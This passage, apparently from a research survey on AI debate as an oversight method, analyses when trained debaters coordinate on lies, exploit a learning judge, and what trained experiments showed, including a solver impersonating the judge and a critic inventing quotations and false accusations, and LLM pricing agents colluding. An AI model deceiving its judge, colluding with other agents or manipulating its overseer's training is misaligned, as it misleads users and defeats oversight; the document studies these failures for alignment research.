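| Judge | 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105 | Always checks A: 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.05 = 0.0975. Always checks B: the same |
| Alice | 0 | Always honest: −0.9 + 0.05 × 2 = −0.8. Always lies in A, or always in B: −1.3 |

The judge checks each framing half the time, so a fixed lie scores −0.5 on average. Subtracting Bob's average score of 0.8 gives the figure of −1.3. Bob is in the same position as Alice.

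The distribution is also a correlated equilibrium, since no player would gain by deviating after hearing its part. A debater's choice does not affect its opponent's score, so only its own score matters here.

| Part assigned | Average if followed | Average from the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Debater lies in A | 0.84 | Honest: 0. Lies in B: −1.84 |
| Debater is honest | 0 | Lies in A or in B: −0.5 |
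| Judge checks A | 0.105 | Checks B: 0.09 |

The corresponding parts for B give the same numbers. The judge gains the least from following its part. When it checks A, there is a 90% chance that both debaters are lying in B, but catching both would earn it only 0.1. It does slightly better by checking A, where it has a 10% chance of earning 1.05 for catching a single liar.

In earlier sections, low swap regret ruled out lying because each of the debater's lies had an honest alternative that did better. Here, a lie does better than honesty whenever the judge isn't checking for it, so even a debater with no swap regret can keep lying.

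A large enough bonus would solve the problem. Suppose the judge earns δ for each caught lie in addition to reward 2. In a CCE, the judge must do at least as well as it would by tossing a coin. Compared with tossing a coin, it loses δ(M − C)/2 on the bonuses and gains at most C/2 on the points for single liars, so δ(M − C) ≤ C. The debaters' conditions still require M ≥ 2C, so M − C is at least C. If δ is above 1, both conditions can hold only if nobody lies. If δ is between 0 and 1, the largest dishonest share is 3/(3 + δ), which is 98% at δ = 0.05 and 75% at δ = 1.

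### A judge that lags behind the debaters

This equilibrium needs no mediator. It can arise if the judge's updates lag behind the debaters':

1. For nine rounds, both debaters lie in B while the judge still checks A.
2. The judge switches to B. One debater has just become honest, and the judge catches the other.
3. Both debaters start lying in A, while the judge keeps checking B for nine rounds.
4. The judge switches to A and catches one debater, and the cycle starts again.

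If the debaters take turns being caught in each framing, this cycle produces exactly the distribution in the table. The judge could look reliable throughout because every accusation it makes is correct, but it catches only one lie in 19.

Ordinary training might never produce this cycle, which requires the debaters to change framing soon after the judge catches up.

If training did produce it, the developer could save checkpoints of the judge and use a randomly chosen one for each debate while the debaters keep training. This frozen mixture would check each framing half the time, so a lie would score 0.5 less than honesty and the debaters would learn to stop lying. This might not help under reward 2, because in the dishonest Nash equilibrium every checkpoint checks only A.

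The developer could also update the judge several times for each update of the debaters. Under reward 3, a judge that adapted fully to the debaters each time would check the framing in which both were lying. Each debater would then score −2, and either could gain 2 by becoming honest. Under reward 2, the judge would still have no reason to check that framing.

The judge also needs to randomise. Hartline shows that any deterministic learner has constant regret per round in the worst case, because an opponent who knows its rule can predict every choice. In this game, debaters who could predict the judge's next check would lie in the other framing every time. The judge would catch no lies, although under reward 1 the better of its two fixed strategies would have caught at least one per round on average.

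### Exploiting a judge that learns

So far, all three players have only minimized their regret. A debater that understood how the judge learns could give up reward early in training to influence the judge's later verdicts.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study how much a strategic player, the optimizer, can gain against a single learner. They compare the optimizer's payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to one mixed strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply, with ties broken in the optimizer's favor. Under mild assumptions, the optimizer can earn at least about this much per round against any no-regret learner.

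It can earn more against some learners. The table adapts an example by Deng and colleagues to a debater with two styles of argument and a judge with three rules for scoring. Each cell gives the debater's payoff, then the judge's.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Style 1** | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Style 2** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the debater commits to using style 2 more than half the time, the judge's best reply is rule 2, and the debater loses 2. If it commits to using style 2 half the time or less, no rule gives it a positive average payoff.

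Now suppose the judge is a mean-based learner such as Hedge, which favours the rule with the highest total payoff so far. Over 1,000 rounds, the debater can exploit it as follows:

1. The debater uses style 1 for 500 rounds. The judge settles on rule 1, and the debater earns about 0. By the end of this phase, the totals for rules 1 and 3 are near 0, while rule 2 stands at −500.
2. The debater switches to style 2. Rule 1 now loses 1 per round and soon falls behind rule 3.
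3. Rule 2 would now earn the judge 1 per round, but its total does not return to 0 until the last round. The judge therefore uses rule 3 for nearly all of the second half, and the debater earns 2 each time.

The debater averages about 1 per round instead of 0. The judge has almost no external regret, because no single rule would have earned it much more over the whole run. But it would have gained about 0.5 per round by replacing rule 3 with rule 2, so it has high swap regret.

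Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner has no swap regret. The same is true if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two strategies. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an optimizer averages more than the Stackelberg value per round. If the algorithm's total swap regret can reach R, the extra gain in that game is at least R/2.

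The judge in the constructed game has only two strategies, so a debater facing that judge alone could not exploit it in this way. This protection does not rule out the equilibrium with 95% dishonesty, because neither debater profits from it. Each averages a payoff of 0, as it would if both were honest.

Debates with several turns need a stronger condition than low swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines "profile swap regret" for a class of games that includes those played in turns, and proves that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation. Efficient algorithms can keep total profile swap regret to the order of √T over T rounds, but calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard. A developer might therefore be able to train a judge to have low profile swap regret but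 be unable to confirm it from the training logs.

### When the other debater is learning too

These results concern one learner, but a strategic debater faces two, its opponent and the judge. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that low swap regret for each learner separately is then no longer enough.

In their example, two learners each try to match a third player's choice of 0 or 1, while the third player wants the learners to disagree with each other. Both learners use the same standard algorithm for low swap regret, so they choose 1 with the same probability p. They draw independently, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1/2. The third player keeps p close to 1/2 by alternating strictly between 0 and 1. If it instead chose at random with fixed probabilities, chance runs of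 the same number would push their shared p away from 1/2, and the learners would agree more often.

The strategic player therefore does better by planning its sequence than it could with any fixed strategy. The proof guarantees a gain of only about 0.00001 per round, but this guaranteed gain does not shrink as the run gets longer.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that protect the learners jointly. The learners must know each other's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in every round. In that game, the learners keep their own payoffs, and the optimizer tries to push average play away from outcomes in which the learners are at equilibrium with each other. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the set of mixtures of such outcomes. A learner can detect when another stops following the algorithm and switch to an ordinary algorithm with low swap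 regret.

No algorithm can avoid this computation in general. Collina and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm for joint protection could be used to compute approximate Nash equilibria efficiently in any two-player game, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. Special games may be easier, but a general guarantee for a trained judge and an honest debater is unlikely at the scale of language models.

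Ordinary debate training does not obviously create a strategic debater, because rewarding each debate by its own verdict gives a model no direct credit for influencing the judge's later updates. The risk comes from a model that reasons about its own training and deliberately gives up reward, as in the exploration hacking that Buhl and colleagues worry about.

### What wrong verdicts cost

A judge will make mistakes whether it is still learning, frozen or human. Lechner and colleagues study how such errors affect what the debaters learn. Their judge follows a fixed rule, but up to k of its verdicts may be wrong. Their bounds for this case assume that the debaters cooperate, choosing answers and arguments together to make as few mistakes as possible.

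Let d be the smallest limit on mistakes that such debaters can guarantee without randomising when the judge makes no errors. Lechner and colleagues give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. They also construct problems in which every method makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

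Their construction shows why the two numbers multiply. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and there are 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and every argument fails, or it is yes and exactly one argument proves it. Each debate can test two arguments, so testing all 4d takes 2d debates. The debaters don't know the answer during these debates, and they make d mistakes by alternating between yes and no.

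Suppose the judge wrongly rejects the valid argument the first k times it appears. The debaters cannot dismiss an argument until they have tried it more than k times, so the search takes more than k times as long. Lechner and colleagues prove that over 4kd rounds, the debaters make about kd mistakes on average. They are therefore wrong in about 25% of rounds, even though the judge is wrong in at most one round in 4d. With d = 25, the judge is wrong in at most 1% of rounds.

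Random errors can also do disproportionate damage. In another example, an error-free judge gives the correct answer for three out of four combinations of arguments. The debaters choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts, and they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the run. If a random third of the verdicts are made wrong, the share of correct verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then contain no information, so half of the debaters' answers are wrong.

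The method behind the upper bound runs 4k copies of the best learner for an error-free judge, where k is an upper limit on the number of wrong verdicts. The debaters give the answer favoured by most copies, but take their arguments from one copy chosen at random and show the verdict only to that copy. A wrong verdict can therefore mislead only one copy. The method requires knowing k in advance, which a developer training a judge is unlikely to know. If the judge is wrong in 1% of debates, the bound of 16kd exceeds the total number of debates once d reaches 7.

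### Cooperative debaters

In the example by Lechner and colleagues where cooperative debaters learn and opposed ones fail, the judge always announces the correct answer, whatever the debaters say. One question has an unknown answer, and cooperative debaters make at most one mistake on it because they learn the answer from the first verdict.

There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, all with the answer no. For each of these, only one of the Proposer's two possible arguments is sound, and the Proposer cannot know in advance which. A Responder who always says yes can therefore make the Proposer lose half of these debates on average. No strategy can guarantee the Proposer a total regret below T/2 over T rounds.

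A Proposer that always guesses at random on the special question also has a worst-case regret of T/2, so it is optimal by this standard. If only the special question comes up, half of its answers are wrong.

The result shows that minimising worst-case regret permits this failure, but it doesn't show that opposed debaters must fail. If the record consists only of the special question, the best fixed strategy never loses, while random guessing loses half the time. A Proposer with no external regret would therefore learn the answer.

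It is also unclear how to train debaters to cooperate in the way the paper assumes. In the proofs, the debaters choose their answers and arguments with algorithms designed to reduce mistakes. The developer cannot reward both debaters for making fewer mistakes, because the true answers remain hidden. Rewarding something measurable instead, such as a confident verdict, would bring back the problems of shared rewards.

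### Prover–estimator debate

Another approach gives part of the judge's work to a learning debater whose reward is opposed to the other debater's. In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to stop obfuscated arguments, one debater (Alice, the prover) defends an answer and the other (Bob, the estimator) only estimates probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate agrees with her.
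2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which of the smaller claims are true.
4. If these new probabilities are inconsistent with Bob's earlier estimate, Alice gains or loses reward in proportion to the difference, depending on whether she predicted its direction. For example, if Bob's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and Alice said it was too high, she earns 0.3 times a weight for that round.
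5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob learns to estimate what is true, but his reward is always the negative of Alice's, and the human's verdicts follow a fixed rule. The game therefore has only two players, with opposed payoffs.

In the earlier example of a composite number that Alice calls prime, suppose she divides the possible factors into ten intervals. Bob believes the number is composite, and he doesn't have to find the false claim to stay consistent with that belief. He can say that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. If Alice picks an interval without a factor, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that interval into ten and does the same again, it is off by only 0.01. She can't earn much because she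 doesn't know where he is wrong either.

### What the protocol guarantees

The protocol requires arguments that are not too sensitive to errors in any few of the smaller claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of probability at most ε in each smaller claim change the main conclusion with probability at most ρε. Their 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, so Bob gains less from a false estimate than he loses when he has to correct it.

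With d levels of smaller claims, an honest Alice who can answer every claim in a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be made smaller by giving Bob more computing power. This second guarantee doesn't require stability. If an argument is too delicate, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one gains no advantage.

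The difference in reward can be small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns about 0.0039, and answering 10% of questions wrongly lowers the limit on her reward by only 0.0004. η must be smaller than 0.0004 for this difference to be detectable. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), so each claim can have only a few parts. Even so, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training needs only about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, rather than the roughly q^d it would need if Bob picked one of the q smaller claims at random at every level. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that a protocol that can only query human judgments, without knowing how they are made, needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to find a false claim.

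The proof uses a no-regret algorithm to construct Bob's strategy. Bob starts by treating every outcome as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the algorithm adjusts them to pass that test. A regret bound limits how many adjustments he needs. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that nobody can run the algorithm, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers.

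### Why the prover has to move first

Bob's strategy in the proof depends on Alice's, so hers must be fixed first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice is the leader. She chooses the strategy that earns her the most when Bob best-responds to it, and Bob may use more computation than she does. If suitable stable arguments exist for almost all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium, where ε is a chosen error level. The guarantee covers her answers, but not the honesty of her supporting arguments or of Bob's estimates.

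Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best reply. This is the same remedy as for the lagging judge in the constructed game, but here Bob's reward also gives him a reason to expose every error he can find.

No-regret training could reach the same result on average. As Deng and colleagues note, Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide in constant-sum games when the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, and the average play of no-regret learners in these games approaches a Nash equilibrium. However, Alice's average policy is a mixture of her checkpoints, and the limit on her reward applies to a single strategy from a permitted set. The limit therefore holds for this mixture only if the set includes it and Bob has enough computing power to learn a good reply.

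## What trained debates have shown

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from training a large language model on debates about mathematics. Debate made the model's answers more accurate, but the rewards were so close to constant-sum that the study could not test for coordinated dishonesty. Evidence that learners coordinate under shared rewards comes from other settings, mainly simulated markets and cooperative tasks.

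### A maths debate before a frozen judge

In this study, Alice solves a competition-style problem and Bob criticises her solution. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen, judges whether Alice's final answer is right by voting eight times. Alice's reward is r, the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. Bob also receives a penalty that grows as he exceeds his word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. A debater whose hidden reasoning has the wrong format gets −1 instead of its usual reward.

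Alice may give any answer, whereas debaters in earlier work such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Those debaters' lies therefore reveal little about which behavior the reward encourages.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
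| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with known answers. This result is based on three runs without a critic, four debate runs and one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate reaches a higher peak than training without a critic, but they warn that this is overconfident because the estimate treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

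The runs with and without a critic differed more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. She did not do this in the debate runs, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Bob behaved worse. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. Later he rarely did, and instead objected to trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie, because they deploy only Alice's first answer. This report counts Bob's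 lies toward the dishonest share, so high accuracy here does not imply that the share is low.

The advantage of honesty seems to have differed between the roles. When a prompt told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, training overrode the prompt, and her accuracy recovered to nearly its usual peak. When a prompt told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob against a frozen Alice. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

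### Why the critic's dominance is a failure of the judge

Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in the runs where Bob had no word limit and won almost every debate. This was probably because Alice's reward was close to zero whether or not she was right, so it no longer trained her to be right.

This outcome did not require Alice's cooperation, and she lost exactly as much as Bob gained. In a constant-sum game, every CCE gives each debater the same average payoff as a Nash equilibrium, so the debaters gain nothing by coordinating. The format and length penalties can make the total payoff vary, but each debater can avoid them. If both do, the zero-sum theorem still applies, because its proof requires a constant sum only for the strategies the debaters actually play.

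The problem is the payoffs that the judge's verdicts create. If the judge favours a long, emphatic critique whatever Alice writes, writing one is Bob's best strategy, and he does so in every Nash equilibrium. A learning algorithm with lower regret would only exploit the judge more thoroughly.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve and judge most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

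Experiments without training also suggest that the judge matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five stronger debating models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points. It made no measurable difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis.

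Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, which can make the total reward vary. In preliminary runs, training with draws did no better than training without a critic. Debates against a frozen critic, which cannot learn to coordinate, did no better either, so the result is not evidence of coordination.

### What cross-play between checkpoints can detect

A steady win rate in self-play can mean that both debaters have stopped learning or that they are improving at the same pace. To distinguish these cases, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, in which models from different points in training play each other. In a run with a 100-word limit, each debater faced opponents from the same checkpoint, from 5% of training earlier, and from 5% later.

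Later versions of Alice won more often against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

Each of these comparisons measures the gain from one possible change of policy. If a later Alice beats a given Bob more often than the Alice trained alongside him did, the earlier Alice could have earned at least that much more against him. If the later Alice does no better, the comparison shows only that switching to her policy would not have helped against that Bob. External regret compares Alice's record with that of the single fixed policy that would have done best over all versions of Bob in the run, and that policy may not resemble any checkpoint near hers.

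A window of 5% can also miss slow cycles. In the earlier example of self-play that abandons honesty, the fourth dishonest style lasts for 80 of the 150 units of time. For most of that stretch, checkpoints 5% apart would use the same style, so learning would seem to have finished.

Win rates can completely fail to reveal coordination. In the framing game, when both debaters always lie, each wins half the debates. If Alice instead faces a version of Bob from a training step when he used the other framing, each still wins half, and the only change is that they lose the matching bonus. A cross-play test for coordination must therefore record the debaters' total rewards as well as who won. Recording total rewards would have made little difference in Kenton and colleagues' study, which had no such bonus.

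### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both models in the prover–estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the estimator does part of the judge's work. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and were then trained separately. Larger commercial language models replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and deciding by majority vote.

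Training ran for up to 100 iterations:

1. The two models held three debates about each sampled claim.
2. The estimator trained in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a claim and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false).
3. The prover trained in every fifth iteration, with a KL penalty. Its reward was higher when it exposed the estimator's errors and when its claims led to the correct answer.

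This schedule follows the advice to update the estimator more often than the prover. However, the estimator here minimises its own prediction error instead of the prover's reward, as it did in the original design, so the two rewards need not sum to a constant and the zero-sum theorem does not apply.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model remained almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the main one. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

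Guan and Hou describe agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into "non-informative equilibria". Such an equilibrium is possible in principle, because if the prover's claims are noise, the estimator may learn to ignore them, and the prover then has no reason to improve them. But calling the outcome an equilibrium requires evidence that neither model could have done better, and the estimator apparently could have, since the passage contained the information it needed.

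The results also show no sign of a coordinated CCE. Learners that coordinate through their training history have to keep changing their policies together, and this prover hardly changed. The simplest explanation is failed optimisation, since the prover was updated only once every five iterations, at most 20 times in 100 iterations, and on noisy rewards. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. Their experiment shows that a favourable equilibrium in theory doesn't guarantee a usable training signal, but it provides little evidence about which equilibria a better-trained pair would reach.

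### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Simulated price competition is a closer test of coordination. In the simplest version, two firms choose prices, and the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. High prices benefit both firms and harm customers, much as matching lies can benefit two debaters and harm the user.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this market has the same gap between correlated equilibria and CCEs as the framing game. In every correlated equilibrium, each firm earns at most the margin of one step on the price scale. But some CCEs have much higher prices, so learners with low external regret could in theory keep prices high.

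Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms with each other and with themselves, which made 28 markets. They ran each market ten times, for ten million periods per run. Prices ended near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 markets, including the one where Exp3, which guarantees only low external regret, played itself. Like the earlier results on Hedge, this suggests that ordinary learners often avoid the bad outcomes that low external regret permits.

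The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. Against itself, it kept prices at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is marginal cost and 1 is the highest price allowed. To check whether such outcomes were Nash equilibria, Bichler and colleagues calculated NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. NashConv was at most 7.1 profit units in all but three markets but 217 for UCB against itself, so UCB's high prices were not a Nash equilibrium. They need not be a CCE either, because UCB guarantees low regret only when payoffs follow a fixed random distribution, and they don't when a competitor is also learning.

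Convergence could also be slow. Prices became competitive within 10,000 periods when both firms observed each other's prices and used them to learn, but took a median of 600,000 periods when neither did. A debate run that stops early could therefore end in a bad phase, even if its algorithm would eventually leave that phase.

Two copies of a language model kept prices high when each chose one price per period after receiving the recent price history, including its rival's prices. When each copy received only a summary and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods, prices moved toward the competitive level.

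Other experiments suggest how the models do this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises a study by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Customers had some preference between the two products, so the cheaper firm did not win all of them. The agents could not communicate, and their prompts did not mention collusion, but prices rose above the Nash level. The agents tended to follow each other's price changes. When Fish and colleagues inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's notes, the agent charged more.

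Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using 21 runs for each of two prompts. Prices exceeded the Nash level in 76% of runs with a prompt that stressed protecting profits, and in 29% with one that mentioned undercutting competitors. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Charging the firms expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the Nash level.

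These agents coordinated by reading the history and anticipating how their rival would respond, with no change to their weights. High prices sustained by the threat of a price war can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so they are not evidence of a CCE that is not a Nash equilibrium. A debater with no record of previous debates cannot coordinate this way and would need to learn a convention through weight updates.

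### Partners who learn to rely on each other

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose weights do change. Each agent receives a shared reward minus a penalty for its own actions. In a cooking game, two agents both earned 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either delivered it to a pot. Each lost 0.2 points for every move it made, and a collision carried a penalty of 2. With a standard policy-gradient method, all 30 training runs ended with one agent doing the work while the other stayed put.

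Both agents learned this coordination under a shared reward, but a Nash equilibrium can explain it. Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler game in which both players earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces a player's payoff by 0.4. If one works, the other earns 1 by resting and only 0.6 by joining in. The worker earns 0.6 and would earn nothing by stopping, so neither player gains by changing alone.

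Pairing agents from separate training runs (cross-play) revealed free-riding, because two agents that had both learned to leave the work to a partner achieved little together. Qu and colleagues then removed the free-riding by training agents against an adversary that imitated their partner but tried to lower their reward.

Qu and colleagues also tried the method on pairs of language models solving school maths problems. The two models answered separately, then revised their answers twice after reading each other's. No judge chose between them, and a pair succeeded only if both final answers were correct. When they paired models that had trained separately, adversarial training raised the success rate in all six combinations. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%, and the others were between about 2 and 4 percentage points. The adversarially trained pairs also went from one correct answer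 to two wrong ones less often.

The standard method therefore made the models worse at handling an unfamiliar partner's mistakes. But each setting had only one training run, and giving in to a mistaken partner isn't necessarily dishonest. The experiment shows that language models can become dependent on the partners they trained with. Coordinated lying requires this dependence, but the dependence is not itself coordinated lying.

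### A test that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments separates all three explanations for dishonest debaters: a bad Nash equilibrium, a CCE that no Nash equilibrium contains, and failed optimisation. A developer could do so with a known shared reward and a complete record of training:

1. Choose questions about documents that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. A checker with the document can then label statements that the speaker could have known to be false.
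2. Keep the judge frozen and pay both debaters a bonus λ when their framings match. Train separate runs with λ at 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3. The runs with no bonus are constant-sum controls.
3. Save both debaters' policies at many training steps. For every debate, log the step, both texts, the verdict and each part of the reward.
4. After training, train a new policy for each role against opponents drawn at random from the saved checkpoints, without telling it which step they come from. Its average payoff estimates what the best fixed policy would have earned.
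5. Measure the original debaters' average payoffs twice, first with both policies from the same step (joint) and then with each from an independently chosen step (shuffled).
6. Run the earlier test for swap regret, which replaces lies with honest counterparts, but compare the full rewards, including the bonus.

Step 4 needs saved policies, not just saved texts, because an opponent that speaks second has to reply to openings that did not appear in training.

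External regret is the best fixed policy's payoff minus the joint payoff. Subtracting the shuffled payoff instead shows whether the averaged policies form a Nash equilibrium.

| Explanation | Best fixed policy minus joint payoff | Best fixed policy minus shuffled payoff | Gain from replacing lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Nash equilibrium | about 0 | about 0 | 0 or less |
| CCE that no Nash equilibrium contains | 0 or less | positive | positive |
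| Failed optimisation | positive | usually positive | either |

For example, if both debaters always lie in matching framings in the framing game with λ = 0.3 and an honest edge of 0.1, the joint payoff is 0.3, the shuffled payoff is 0.15 and the best fixed policy earns 0.25. Subtracting the joint and shuffled payoffs from the best fixed policy's payoff gives the first two differences, −0.05 and 0.10. Replacing a lie gains 0.10, so the results match the second row.

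The last column is needed because debaters can also alternate between an honest Nash equilibrium and a dishonest one. Their averaged policies would not form a Nash equilibrium, but replacing a lie would lower the reward.

The dishonest share can also be checked against the earlier bound. With an honest edge of 0.1, two framings and negligible regret, the bound allows shares of at most 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% at the four values of λ. A share that rises with λ supports coordination as the explanation, but if lying is just as common without a bonus, the judge or the optimiser is the more likely cause.

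The developer should also compare the share under joint and shuffled sampling. Shuffling cannot change the share if the debaters speak simultaneously, but if they take turns, Bob may let a lie stand only when it follows the convention he currently shares with Alice. A fall in dishonesty after shuffling would then be direct evidence that the lies depended on coordination.

The differences are small, so measuring them takes many debates. If each debate has a payoff of 1 or 0, about 10,000 debates are enough to estimate an average payoff to within 0.01. With three runs for each value of λ, the test needs 12 original training runs and 24 more to train the new policies.

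The main problem is in step 4, because training a new policy can fail as the original training did. The new policy's payoff is only a lower bound on what the best fixed policy would get, so finding no gain does not prove that regret is low. The developer should first run the same training against an opponent with a planted weakness, and trust a negative result only if the training finds that weakness. The new policy should also start from the original model instead of a trained debater, which might have learned to avoid the arguments that would expose its opponent.
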